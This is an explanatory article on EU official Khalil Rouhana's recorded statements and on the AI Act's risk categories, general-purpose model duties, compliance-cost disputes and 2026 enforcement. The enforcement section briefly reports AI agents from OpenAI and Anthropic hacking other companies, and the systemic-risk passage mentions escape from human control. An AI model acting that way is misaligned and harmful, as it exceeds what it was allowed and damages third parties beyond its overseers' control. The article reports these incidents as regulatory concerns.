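# Khalil Rouhana and the EU AI Act's risk-based approach

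## Rouhana's role at the Commission and the record of his statements

Khalil Rouhana is an engineer who spent most of his career at the European Commission, the EU's executive body. On 1 December 2016 he became Deputy Director-General of DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy. His portfolio included artificial intelligence. DG CONNECT later drafted the EU's AI Act, which the Commission proposed on 21 April 2021. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

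Under the Act's risk-based approach, the strictness of the rules for an AI system depends on the harm its use could do. *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Mazzini, 2021), presented for DG CONNECT eight days after the proposal, outlines a law that bans social scoring (rating people by their behaviour), allows recruitment software only if it meets set requirements and passes an advance check, and leaves minimal-risk systems alone.

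Rouhana's portfolio put him close to this work, but the surviving public statements under his name date from 2018 and 2020, before the AI Act was proposed.

### Career and office

According to Europeana's *Khalil Rouhana*, a short official biography, Rouhana earned a master's degree in electrical and electronic engineering at Supélec, a French engineering school, and started out as a research and development engineer in the aeronautics industry. He worked for the French University in Beirut, founded an engineering company, and for five years ran an institute and school of engineering in France. He joined the Commission in 1992 as a project officer in ESPRIT, an EU research programme in information technology, where he worked on high-performance computing and emerging technologies. He later headed the unit for research and innovation strategy in information technology, and then two directorates,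 the second of which was Digital Industry.

The Digital Industry post is the first that connects him with the regulation of AI. His directorate supported research in microelectronics, photonics, robotics and AI, and managed the EU's partnerships with companies in those fields. According to European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile*, it also covered the legal side of digitised industry, "such as liability and safety of autonomous systems". Deciding whether an autonomous machine is safe enough to sell is similar to what the AI Act later required of the makers of high-risk systems. The profile does not include Rouhana's opinion on this question.

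As deputy director-general, he took on a wider field covering research, innovation and industrial strategy, digital tools for governments and for social problems, cybersecurity, and AI. AI was therefore one of several subjects in his work, and regulation was only one part of AI policy, alongside funding and skills. The same is roughly true of his recorded remarks.

The Commission's staff work in departments called directorates-general, each run by a career official called a director-general. Roberto Viola became director-general of DG CONNECT in 2015 and still held the post when Armangau (2024) reported his views in *AI needs no more rules, says EU Commission tech chief*. A deputy director-general ranks just below, typically oversees a group of the department's directorates, and represents the department at meetings and conferences. The commissioners, who are the Commission's political members,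 rank above the officials and adopt legislative proposals collectively. No single official therefore decides the Commission's position on AI, and one who speaks at a public event in an official capacity normally presents the position the Commission has agreed.

In May 2018, Viola confirmed to the European Parliament's industry committee that the department planned no legislation on AI before the Commission's term ended in autumn 2019, according to Agence Europe, a Brussels news service. He was describing the institution's plans, and his statement does not show whether he personally wanted a law.

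This habit is more pronounced in the European Commission's *The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence Minutes of the 1st Meeting* (2018), which covers a meeting Rouhana opened the following month. Twenty Commission staff attended, and the minutes attribute the answers to outside experts' questions to "the Commission" without naming an official. So even a clear statement by Rouhana in office would mainly be evidence of the Commission's views. His own priorities would show, if at all, in what he chose to emphasize.

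### How the Act came about

The Commission published a European strategy on AI in April 2018, but Viola's answer to Parliament makes clear that it had no bill in preparation. The next steps in the timeline of the European Commission's *A European approach to Artificial Intelligence* were non-legislative. A first Coordinated Plan on AI came out in December 2018. The High-Level Expert Group, a panel drawn from universities, companies and civil society, wrote guidelines for trustworthy AI in 2018 and 2019, and a list that organisations could use to assess their own systems came out in 2020.

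Legislation became a real prospect with the White Paper, a consultation document that the Commission presented alongside a data strategy on 19 February 2020, according to the European Commission's *Shaping Europe's digital future* (2020). One half of the White Paper, the "ecosystem of excellence", covered research, investment and uptake. The other half, the "ecosystem of trust", covered rules, and in it the Commission suggested mandatory requirements for high-risk AI and a check before sale. A public consultation followed.

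Two commissioners, Margrethe Vestager and Thierry Breton, presented the proposal on 21 April 2021, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes new rules on artificial intelligence*. It then went to the EU's two lawmaking bodies, the European Parliament and the Council, in which the national governments sit. Parliament adopted its negotiating position in June 2023, according to the French think tank Renaissance Numérique (2023). Most of the trilogues, in which Parliament, Council and Commission negotiate the final text of an EU law, took place after that, and the three reached a deal in December 2023. In *EU policy for Artificial Intelligence*, Gaudillat (2025), speaking for the European AI Office, the Commission body that helps enforce the Act, said it entered into force on 1 August 2024.

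### The end of his term

Commission officials defend the Commission's position in trilogues, so it matters whether Rouhana was still in the department in 2023. His biography gives a start date for his term as deputy director-general but no end date. He still held the post on 9 October 2020, when he closed the conference described in the European Commission's *Second European AI Alliance Assembly* (2020).

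Two later appointments are relevant to the question. Thomas Skordas, who had run DG CONNECT's directorate for Digital Excellence and Science Infrastructure since March 2017, became a deputy director-general in May 2022, according to the Delphi Economic Forum's *Thomas Skordas*. On 12 October 2022 the Commission appointed Renate Nikolay to the same rank in the same department. She came from outside DG CONNECT, having been head of cabinet to Vice-President Věra Jourová since 2014, according to Changeur's *European Commission appoints four new Deputy Directors-General*.

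Neither notice names Rouhana. A directorate-general can have more than one deputy, so a new appointment does not show that an earlier deputy has left, let alone when. But two new deputies within five months make it likely that he had left by the end of 2022, and therefore that he did not speak for the Commission in the 2023 trilogues. Without a document that dates his departure, both conclusions are inferences. There is also no evidence that he took part in the trilogues.

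### What he is on record as saying

Rouhana made his fullest recorded statement on AI when he opened the expert group's first meeting, in Brussels on 27 June 2018. The European Commission's minutes summarize the statement and include very few of his own words.

Rouhana began by saying that AI should benefit citizens as much as possible. He said Europe was strong in research, industry and services but slower than the United States and Asia to increase investment, and he wanted that corrected. He then set out the three pillars of the April strategy: technology, industrial capacity and uptake; preparation for social and economic change; and "an appropriate ethical and legal framework". For the first pillar, he cited funding of €20 billion a year beyond 2020 and measures including centres of excellence and a wider network of Digital Innovation Hubs, which help companies adopt new technology.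 For the second, he spoke of keeping talent in Europe and retraining workers.

On the third pillar, he stressed fundamental rights and European values. He looked to the group for an ethical framework that would give citizens fair access and fair treatment. He said the goal was that "AI is not for the Elite, it is for Everyone", which is his only phrase in quotation marks in the minutes.

The timing suggests that the words "legal framework" were not early notice of the AI Act. Six weeks earlier, Viola had ruled out an AI bill for that Commission's term, and the Commission wanted the group to produce ethics guidelines and a policy and investment strategy. Rouhana may have meant existing law, such as the rules on product safety and liability that his old directorate had followed. The summary doesn't make clear which he meant, and it contains no grading of AI systems by risk.

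The question session dealt more directly with regulation, but the answers are attributed to "the Commission" rather than to a named official. One participant argued that a legal framework to protect consumers should develop in parallel with the ethical one, and the Commission agreed that implementation would have to cover legal protections. It also favoured a broad definition of AI and saw a need for policy on "sandboxes", controlled settings in which developers can try out new systems. The AI Act later provided for these. Rouhana was in the chair and may have given some of the answers, but so may Lucilla Sioli, the DG CONNECT official who had just explained the group's work plan, or Carl-Christian Buhr, from the cabinet of the responsible commissioner. The answers can be cited as the Commission's position in June 2018, but not as statements by Rouhana.

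The 2019 sources are only programmes and speaker lists, which show that Rouhana was due to speak but contain none of his words. DIGITALEUROPE (2019), a trade association for the digital industry, included him in a list of speakers in February. The first assembly of the European AI Alliance, the Commission's forum for anyone interested in AI policy, was set for 26 June in Brussels, according to the invitation, the European Commission's *Join the first European AI Alliance Assembly* (2019). The Commission's programme for the day lists Rouhana on a panel on international governance, alongside speakers from the Council of Europe, UNESCO and the OECD, and for the closing conclusions. It does not list him as a speaker at the workshop on the legal framework for AI, entitled "50 shades of (self?)-regulation".

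His latest known statement is the closing address to the second AI Alliance Assembly, which the Commission held online on 9 October 2020 for some 1,900 participants. This event was much more closely related to the Act, as the organisers wanted to reflect on the results of the White Paper consultation and on a possible future law. Earlier that day, one workshop debated the risk-based approach, and in another, Kilian Gross, a head of unit in DG CONNECT, explained how an independent body might check a high-risk system. Just before Rouhana spoke, Dragoş Tudorache, chair of the Parliament's special committee on AI, said that the Commission was on the right path to regulate AI and that the technology needed proper boundaries.

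Rouhana, whose surname the European Commission misspelt as "Rouhanda" in its report, agreed that Europe should preserve its values and carry them into its economy and society. He then spoke mostly about opportunities, saying that AI could improve public services, health and the environment and boost the economy, and that the pandemic had shown how large these opportunities were. He said the Commission's budget was helping to build computing capacity, infrastructure and common data sets, and to support testing and deployment. He ended by saying it was crucial to find a way to promote innovation while making sure that AI helps put values into practice across Europe.

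That last remark and the "ethical and legal framework" of 2018 are the closest his recorded words come to the subject of the Act. The remark joins two aims that the Commission also claimed for its proposal six months later. It does not cover how to reconcile them, which uses to treat as high-risk or who should do the checking. The report only paraphrases his address in a single paragraph, so he may have been more specific than the text suggests.

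Fourteen web searches, twelve in English and two in French, found no statement by Rouhana on the AI Act itself. They did not cover the German or Arabic press, recordings of events or the later AI Alliance Assemblies. They included only one set of European Parliament committee minutes, *Audition commune sur la dimension politique extérieure de l'IA* (2021), which covers hearings on AI on 1 and 4 March 2021 and does not name him. A speech or interview could easily exist in the sources they missed.

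In the material found, people other than Rouhana explained the proposal. Vestager and Breton launched it. Two days later Sioli presented it in *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), at a webinar held by CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and Mazzini presented it at the European Law Institute on 29 April. Gross spoke for the Commission at a European Internet Forum debate on the proposed Act, hosted by Tudorache on 7 December. Perhaps the department left detailed questions to the directors and heads of unit who worked on the file, or perhaps a short search missed Rouhana's appearances. Sioli was by then Director for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Industry, a post close to the one Rouhana had held before December 2016, but her slides document the Commission's position and cannot be treated as his statements.

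## How the Act sorts AI by risk, and why general-purpose AI did not fit

The Commission's April 2021 proposal graded AI mainly by use, so the same technique could face strict rules in a hospital and none in a video game. In her slides that month, Sioli justified this approach by explaining that AI systems can be opaque, complex, unpredictable and partly autonomous, and that they depend on data. In some uses this creates risks to safety and fundamental rights, and it makes existing law harder to enforce. In June, Orssich (2021), another DG CONNECT official, charted the proposal's four risk levels. In his known statements, Rouhana does not discuss these levels or the criticism they drew.

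### The four levels

The proposal banned four practices in the highest risk category: subliminal manipulation likely to cause physical or psychological harm, exploitation of people made vulnerable by age or disability in ways likely to cause such harm, social scoring by public authorities, and police use of "real-time" biometric identification in public places, such as live facial recognition on street cameras. Police could still use real-time identification to look for crime victims and missing children, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in serious crimes.

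The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two ways a system outside the bans can be high-risk. One is based on product law. The EU already regulates machinery, toys, lifts, medical devices and many other products, and requires an independent body to check some of them before sale. An AI system is high-risk if it is one of these regulated products, or a safety component of one, and the product needs that check. AI-based medical software is an example.

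The other way is through Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and the supply of water, gas and electricity
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- essential private and public services, including credit scoring
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

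The annex lists particular uses within each area, so a system is not high-risk just because it is used in one of them. In education, for example, the list includes software that evaluates what students have learned but not software that plans a school's timetable. The provider of a high-risk system must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy, and must put the system through a conformity assessment before sale.

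Below this level, the proposal required only disclosure. Chatbots had to disclose that they were AI, and anyone publishing a deepfake had to label it. Orssich noted that the levels can overlap, so a chatbot that interviews job candidates can be high-risk and also have to disclose that it is AI.

All other AI systems faced no new duties. In its announcement, *Europe fit for the Digital Age*, the European Commission put the vast majority of AI systems in this group, including spam filters and AI-enabled video games.

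### The civil-society criticism and the final categories

The digital-rights network European Digital Rights and more than a hundred other organisations set out their main objections in a joint statement on 30 November 2021. They wanted categories that were easier to change. Under the proposal, the Commission could add uses to Annex III only within its eight areas, and it could not add to the bans or the disclosure duties. Adding a harmful use from any other area would have required a new EU law. Even within the eight areas, the 2021 list had gaps. It included credit scoring but not the pricing of life and health insurance, which legislators added later.

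The groups also thought the bans were too narrow and their exceptions too wide. The facial-recognition ban applied only to police use of live footage, so it did not cover a shop scanning its customers' faces or police searching old recordings. The EU's data protection authorities had already asked in June 2021 for a general ban on automated recognition of people in public places.

Their other main complaint was that the proposal set duties for companies and powers for authorities but did not let people affected by AI systems, such as a job applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring tool, file a complaint or demand an explanation.

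The Commission had argued in the memorandum published with its proposal that traceable systems and strong controls would make effective redress possible. It still makes a similar argument in its questions and answers on the Act, where it says that EU and national law already protect fundamental rights strongly, but that opaque systems can be a problem and the required records let authorities investigate. On the fixed list, the Commission points out that it reviews Annex III every year and can update it. The argument about records has some force, since proof is often the hard part of a discrimination case. But records help only once somebody has opened a case, and a rejected applicant may not know that software was involved.

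The final text went some way towards the critics. Legislators extended the ban on social scoring to private companies. They also banned:

- emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons
- untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV
- biometric categorisation that infers traits such as race or sexual orientation
- predictions that a person will commit a crime, if they rest solely on profiling

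Bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexually explicit content took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The exceptions for live facial recognition were kept but narrowed from 32 kinds of serious crime to 16. Police may search recorded footage for a suspect if a court or an administrative authority approves.

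The Act gave affected people two rights. Anyone can complain to the authority that supervises AI systems in their country, although the Act does not entitle them to a decision on the complaint. If an organisation uses the output of a high-risk system to make a decision about someone that has legal effects, that person can ask the organisation for a clear explanation.

Another change narrowed the high-risk category. Under Article 6 as adopted, a system with a use listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. This exemption covers systems that do a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgment, or do preparatory work for an assessment. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. The provider decides whether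 the exemption applies, and must document its reasoning and register the system. In September 2023, more than a hundred civil-society groups asked legislators to remove the exemption because it would let a company with a stake in the outcome make the first judgment.

The argument for the exemption is that a list alone catches harmless tools along with dangerous ones. In *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Ebers argues that risk-based regulation is right for AI but that important provisions of the Act do not follow it. He thinks the Act contains enough tools to correct this.

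### A model with no single purpose

This sorting depends on a system's intended purpose, which the Act defines as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider". The idea comes from product safety law and works well for products like lifts, whose makers know what they are for. A large language model can draft a letter, debug a program or compare two CVs, and its developer may not have had any of these uses specifically in mind. Such a model has no high-risk purpose and falls outside the high-risk rules if its stated purpose decides its category, but if everything it could do counts, it belongs in most of Annex III at once, and its developer would have to assess uses that other companies have not yet invented. The April 2021 proposal had no rules for such models.

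Suppose one company develops a language model, a software firm builds a product on it, and an employer uses the product to rank job applicants. The model on its own is not in a high-risk category, but the ranking product is, because Annex III covers systems meant to filter job applications and evaluate candidates. The exemption is unlikely to apply, since ranking people on their personal records will normally amount to profiling. Even if a recruiter makes the final choice, a tool that materially influences the decision may still be high-risk, as Angene (2026) points out in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*.

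A firm that sells a recruitment tool built on another company's model is the tool's provider and must show that it meets the Act's requirements. But the firm did not train the model and may know little about the training data or the errors the model tends to make. Article 25 of the Act therefore requires a written agreement in which the model's supplier and the firm specify the information, technical access and other help the firm needs. An employer that uses the tool is a deployer. It must follow the instructions, assign a trained person to oversee the tool and tell applicants that it is using the tool.

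If the firm instead sells a general office assistant and the employer decides to rank applicants with it, the employer becomes the provider and takes on the full set of duties, because it has given the assistant a new, high-risk purpose. The firm must then hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. It owes none of this if it clearly specified that customers must not turn the assistant into a high-risk system. An employer that does so anyway still has all of a provider's duties, but this article gives it no right to the information it needs to fulfil them.

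Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system counts as intended for high-risk uses if its provider presents it as broadly useful without consistently excluding those uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service does not help if the advertising promotes them. A firm that advertised its assistant for any office task could therefore be the provider of a high-risk system from the start. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, takes the opposite view: because the user determines the specific use, the user defines the intended purpose and may take on the provider's duties. The Commission's reading fits the Act's definition better, since the definition refers to the provider's intention. However, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

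### From the Council's text to the December 2023 deal

In its negotiating text of 6 December 2022, the Council tried to extend the high-risk category to general-purpose AI. If a general-purpose system could be put to a high-risk use, its provider would have to meet a version of the high-risk requirements that the Commission would work out later. Providers could avoid this by excluding all high-risk uses in good faith. In the hiring example, the developer would have had duties because of what the employer might do, or none if its instructions ruled out such uses. The Council left the difficult question of what a developer can sensibly check without knowing the use to a later decision.

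OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier, and its popularity made the question much more urgent. In June 2023, Parliament instead wrote separate duties for "foundation models", meaning models trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. Developers would have to reduce foreseeable risks, control the quality of their data, document the model and register it, whatever anyone later built on it. Developers of generative models would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on.

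France, Germany and Italy objected in a joint paper in November 2023. They argued that the risks lie in the applications of AI, not the technology, and they wanted developers to follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. France and Germany were home to two of Europe's best-known model developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, so the paper also served an industrial interest. Its main argument was nevertheless close to the Commission's reasoning in 2021. The argument is weak because, in the hiring example, rules on applications alone would hold the software firm responsible for a model it cannot inspect, and not the developer, who could inspect it.

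The December 2023 deal kept binding rules but made most of them light. Every developer of a general-purpose model has some documentation and disclosure duties, but only developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce risks.

### What model providers must do

All providers of general-purpose models must document the model and pass information to companies that build systems on it. They must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though providers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The software firm in the example benefits mainly from the information about the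 model, which no longer depends entirely on what the firm can negotiate.

The extra duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Commission's examples include help with biological or chemical attacks, large-scale cyberattacks and escape from human control. The Act presumes such risk when training a model took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) operations. A provider can ask the Commission to lift the presumption for a model that is not among the most advanced, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as having systemic risk. Providers of systemic-risk models must notify the Commission, evaluate the models using state-of-the-art methods, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and secure both the model and the hardware it runs on. They can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drew up with input from nearly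 1,000 stakeholders.

The presumption is a clear departure from the 2021 scheme. The amount of computation measures how much effort went into a model and does not directly measure what people will do with it. It is useful because a developer can estimate it before release, when nobody knows how the model will be used. It works less well as a measure of danger, because better training methods can produce a more capable model with the same computation. The Commission's power to designate models partly makes up for this.

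### Enforcement in late 2026

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, and require a provider to take safety measures or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The Commission calls technical talks with providers its "first tool of choice" and keeps the formal powers for cases where talks are not enough.

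The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright.

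The first serious test came when AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked other companies. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By mid-October the AI Office was investigating both companies, but lawyers disputed whether the Act covers such incidents (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Act exempts research and testing before release, which could matter when an incident begins inside a company's own tests. In November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what had changed since (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). No fines or recalls had been reported by then.

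The Commission's capacity is a further limit. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In an open letter that Uuk describes, Pour Demain and other groups warned that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as how much computation a developer has used.

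National authorities would mostly oversee the hiring tool in the example, because they supervise AI systems unless the same company provides both the system and the model. In that case, the European Commission's AI Office generally supervises the system. By March 2026, only eight member states had notified the Commission of their contact points for this work, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The high-risk rules for hiring tools will not apply until 2 December 2027, because the EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus. Until then, the software firm and the employer do not have to comply with them, though the model's developer has duties under the Act that the AI Office can enforce.

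## Conformity assessment, its costs, and whether trust helps innovation

When the high-risk rules take effect in December 2027, the software firm in the hiring example will have to show that its product meets them before selling it. The Commission drew up the procedure in 2021, and companies have disputed its cost ever since. Critics have also questioned how much it protects people.

### From design to sale

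Under the 2021 proposal, the firm begins with risk management, identifying the harm its tool could do, such as marking down women, and reducing that risk. It repeats this for as long as the tool is on the market. It checks that its training data are relevant and representative of the people the tool will rank. It writes technical documentation that lets an authority judge the system, and builds in automatic logs so that someone can trace what happened. A recruiter must be able to understand the tool's output and override it. The tool must also be accurate, robust and secure against attack.

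The firm also needs a quality management system, with written procedures and clear responsibilities for design, testing and record-keeping. The system then undergoes a conformity assessment. For hiring software, the firm's own staff do this by comparing the software and its documentation with the requirements. The firm signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking (a manufacturer's sign that a product meets EU rules) and registers the software in an EU database. After the sale, the firm must monitor the software in use, report serious incidents and cooperate with the authorities (Ivanova, 2023). A substantial change to the software requires a new assessment.

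The Commission proposed outside checks for two groups of high-risk systems. For regulated products such as many medical devices, the independent body that already approves the product, called a notified body, would examine the AI as part of the same assessment. Remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, would need a new assessment by a notified body, but a provider that had applied harmonised standards could do an internal check instead. Providers of all other high-risk systems would check their own systems.

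Harmonised standards matter to those providers too. The law requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, and a standard can turn that into tests and measurements. A firm that follows the standard is presumed to have met the requirement. A firm can comply without one, but it then has to work out what "appropriate" means and defend its answer to an authority, which is hardest for small firms with no regulatory staff.

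No known statement by Rouhana describes this procedure.

### How trust is supposed to help innovation

"On artificial intelligence, trust is a must, not a nice to have," Vestager said when presenting the proposal, as NDTV reported. In the impact assessment published with the proposal, the European Commission argued that binding requirements would make users trust high-risk AI more, which would raise demand and make AI projects more attractive to companies and investors. The rules would also give suppliers legal certainty, making it easier to bring new products to market. But the Commission acknowledged that compliance costs would have the opposite effect, and that the overall result depends on the balance between the two.

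According to the European Commission's *Fostering a European approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2021), EU programmes would invest €1 billion a year in AI, aiming to bring total public and private investment to the €20 billion a year that Rouhana had cited in 2018. Regulatory sandboxes were meant to support both innovation and trust. They offer supervised testing and compliance advice but no exemption from existing law. The Commission cited a study of a financial-sector sandbox in which companies raised on average 15% more capital in the two years after entry, but it had no comparable result for AI.

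Rouhana made a partial version of this argument in a 2019 keynote to EFECS, a European electronics conference. *Foundations for trust* (2020), a summary of the speech by the industry association ARTEMIS, presents trust as a key factor as AI makes all kinds of products more autonomous, particularly given fears about privacy, cybersecurity and concentrated wealth. According to the summary, building that trust required Europe to have accessible data while respecting privacy, as well as connectivity, advanced computing, and secure components that use less power. Rouhana said a "trustful digital transformation" required "the minimum autonomy to shape our fate". He also wanted the regulatory framework adapted to current needs, after consultation.

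In the summary of his speech, Rouhana treats trust as a condition for the spread of AI, as the Commission later did. But the sources of trust in the summary are mostly technical and industrial, and it does not mention checks before sale. Rouhana gave the speech before the White Paper, so it cannot be a defence of the Act.

The Commission argued that rules create trust and that trust increases the use of AI. The first claim is plausible, but an employer who buys a hiring tool sees a CE marking that the seller affixed, and the applicant may see nothing. Showing that trust increases use would require comparing adoption before and after trust changed. The Commission instead cited McKinsey forecasts about the benefits of using AI, which do not explain what makes companies start using it. McKinsey forecast that companies adopting AI quickly would gain about 122% in economic value by 2030, while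 slow adopters could lose around 23% of their cash flow.

The link from wider use to European innovation is the weakest. The Commission observed that European companies buy much of their AI from outside suppliers and that non-EU providers can win market share relatively easily. More trust could therefore increase American companies' sales. The Commission also expected that some providers might move investment into uses the rules do not cover.

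The Commission gave the example of recruitment software that is profitable only if the provider does not have to prevent it from discriminating against women. It wrote that the right to non-discrimination should prevail over the lost business in that case. Protecting that right is a good reason for the rules even if trust does not help innovation.

### What industry objected to

DIGITALEUROPE, the trade association that had listed Rouhana as a speaker in 2019, welcomed the risk-based approach but not the procedure. On the day of the proposal, its director general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, said in *New AI rules must be streamlined* (2021) that small firms with little or no experience of product regulation dominated the AI software business. She called it an open question whether founders in high-risk fields would start their companies in Europe.

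The association raised more specific objections that August, warning that almost all medical software might count as high-risk, although EU medical-device law already set detailed requirements, some of them stricter (DIGITALEUROPE, 2021). The two laws defined terms differently and could conflict. The association also objected that providers would have duties only users could fulfil, since a provider cannot foresee every use of its system or what data a customer will retrain it on. It wanted providers and users to be free to divide these duties by contract.

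DIGITALEUROPE's best example of an unclear duty was the requirement that data be "free of errors and complete". The association called this almost impossible to meet and pointed out that developers sometimes train on faulty data on purpose to make a system robust. Legislators accepted much of this point, and the final Act requires data to be free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible" and in view of the system's purpose. Legislators also required every member state to have at least one sandbox, after the association had complained that the proposal left this optional.

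### The dispute over cost

The Commission estimated compliance costs for an average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. The provider would spend up to €2,763 on data, €4,390 on documentation and €3,627 on information for users, for a total of €10,780. Companies would do some of this work without a law, so the Commission reduced the figure to between €6,000 and €7,000. It called this 4–5% of the development cost, though it is 3.5–4.1%. A notified body's review, where required, would add €3,000 to €7,500, plus €1,000 to €2,000 a day for an audit of the quality management system.

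The Commission excluded two costs from its estimate for providers. It assumed that any competent company already spends the €10,733 needed for accuracy and robustness, and it counted the €7,764 for human oversight as the deployer's cost. It then assumed that 5–15% of AI systems would be high-risk and estimated a maximum cost of €100 million to €500 million for the whole EU in 2025, plus about €100 million for outside checks.

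The Center for Data Innovation, a US think tank, published a far higher figure that July. *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021) put the cost at €31 billion over five years and predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20%. Tech Monitor reported that the Commission called the estimate "flawed", but the Center stood by it.

CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (September 2021), a reply from the researchers whose study the Commission had used for its figures, suggested that Mueller had probably applied their estimate of compliance costs, 17% of investment, to all AI investment in the EU. The arithmetic is consistent with this, since the higher of the two forecasts in the impact assessment adds up to €182 billion for 2021 to 2025, and 17% of that is €30.9 billion. All five cost items, including the two that the Commission left out, total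 €29,277 for a €170,000 system, or about 17%.

The same forecast gives very different totals under different assumptions:

| Share of AI investment covered | Cost as a share of that investment | Total, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 17% | €30.9 billion |
| 10% | 17% | €3.1 billion |
| 10% | 4% | €0.7 billion |

The share of AI that counts as high-risk therefore explains most of the gap, and the cost per system explains most of the rest. The headline figures also cover different periods, five years for the Center and one for the Commission. CEPS was right that €31 billion is a wrong estimate of this law's cost, because most AI systems do not have to meet the high-risk requirements. Mueller himself said that the debate depended on the high-risk share, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021).

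That share was uncertain, however, because the Commission chose 5–15% before legislators had settled the list of high-risk uses. IAPP's *The case of the EU AI Act* reports that in a later survey by appliedAI, a German AI initiative, 33–50% of start-ups thought their technology might be high-risk. Start-ups worried about the law may have been more likely to answer, and the survey measured the share of start-ups rather than of investment. But even at 50%, the Center's method would give about €15 billion, half its published total.

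The Center's argument about small firms was stronger. It warned that a small firm could face costs of up to €400,000 for a high-risk system, mostly for a quality management system. CEPS estimated that setting up a quality management system from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year for maintenance, and conceded that this was a relevant cost for small companies. According to the article on ITIF's site, Commission staff said they had excluded this cost because most companies making AI systems already had a quality management system.

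The impact assessment supports that claim for makers of regulated products and suppliers of remote biometric identification. A start-up selling hiring software is neither, but the Act still requires it to have a quality management system. Even the lower CEPS figure exceeds €174,000, the Commission's figure for the average yearly value added of a small or medium-sized company. Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, likewise noted that the Commission had excluded some of the study's cost categories, and criticised the Center for treating the study and the impact assessment as one source. For a first-time provider, €6,000 to €7,000 is much too low. The final Act eases the problem by letting providers scale the quality management system to their size.

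Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, also called the €32 hourly wage in the Commission's calculation unrealistic for AI developers and compliance staff. He had a point, but doubling the wage would raise the estimate only to between €12,000 and €14,000 per system, far less than the cost of a new quality management system.

### Providers as their own judges

Other critics thought the procedure was too lenient. In June 2021 the EU's data protection authorities asked that outside bodies generally assess high-risk AI. Under the proposal, the firm selling the hiring tool decides whether its data represent applicants fairly and its tests are good enough, then signs the declaration. If it judges badly, the mistake may go unnoticed until an authority inspects the tool or a rejected applicant complains.

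In the impact assessment, the Commission decided against requiring outside checks for all high-risk systems and against relying on internal checks for all of them. It explained in the memorandum published with the proposal that expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to develop, and that internal checks with strong enforcement after sale were a reasonable solution at this early stage.

Cost is a weak argument against outside checks, since the Commission itself estimated that a notified body's review would cost no more than €7,500. The shortage of qualified auditors is a stronger argument. But the Commission's answer also depends on strong enforcement after sale. It expected each member state to need between one and 25 full-time staff for this, which at the lower end would leave one official to supervise every provider in the country.

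Rouhana has no known reply to either industry's objections or the criticism of self-assessment.

### Late standards and the Digital Omnibus

The European Commission asked the European standards bodies to deliver the harmonised standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In its November 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus, the Commission reported that standards, guidance and compliance tools were still lacking, and that member states were late in designating authorities and conformity assessment bodies. It warned that these delays could significantly increase companies' costs.

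The Commission wanted the high-risk rules to start six or twelve months after it had confirmed that standards and other tools were available, with final deadlines in case they never were. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The rules for uses listed in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but the rules will apply even if the standards are late again.

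The final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the rules for Annex III uses were originally due to apply. It partly addresses the complaint about overlap. Under its Articles 2 and 3, the Commission must write the AI requirements for machinery into machinery law, and until then manufacturers can rely on standards adopted under the AI Act. The regulation did not amend the medical-device laws that had worried DIGITALEUROPE most.

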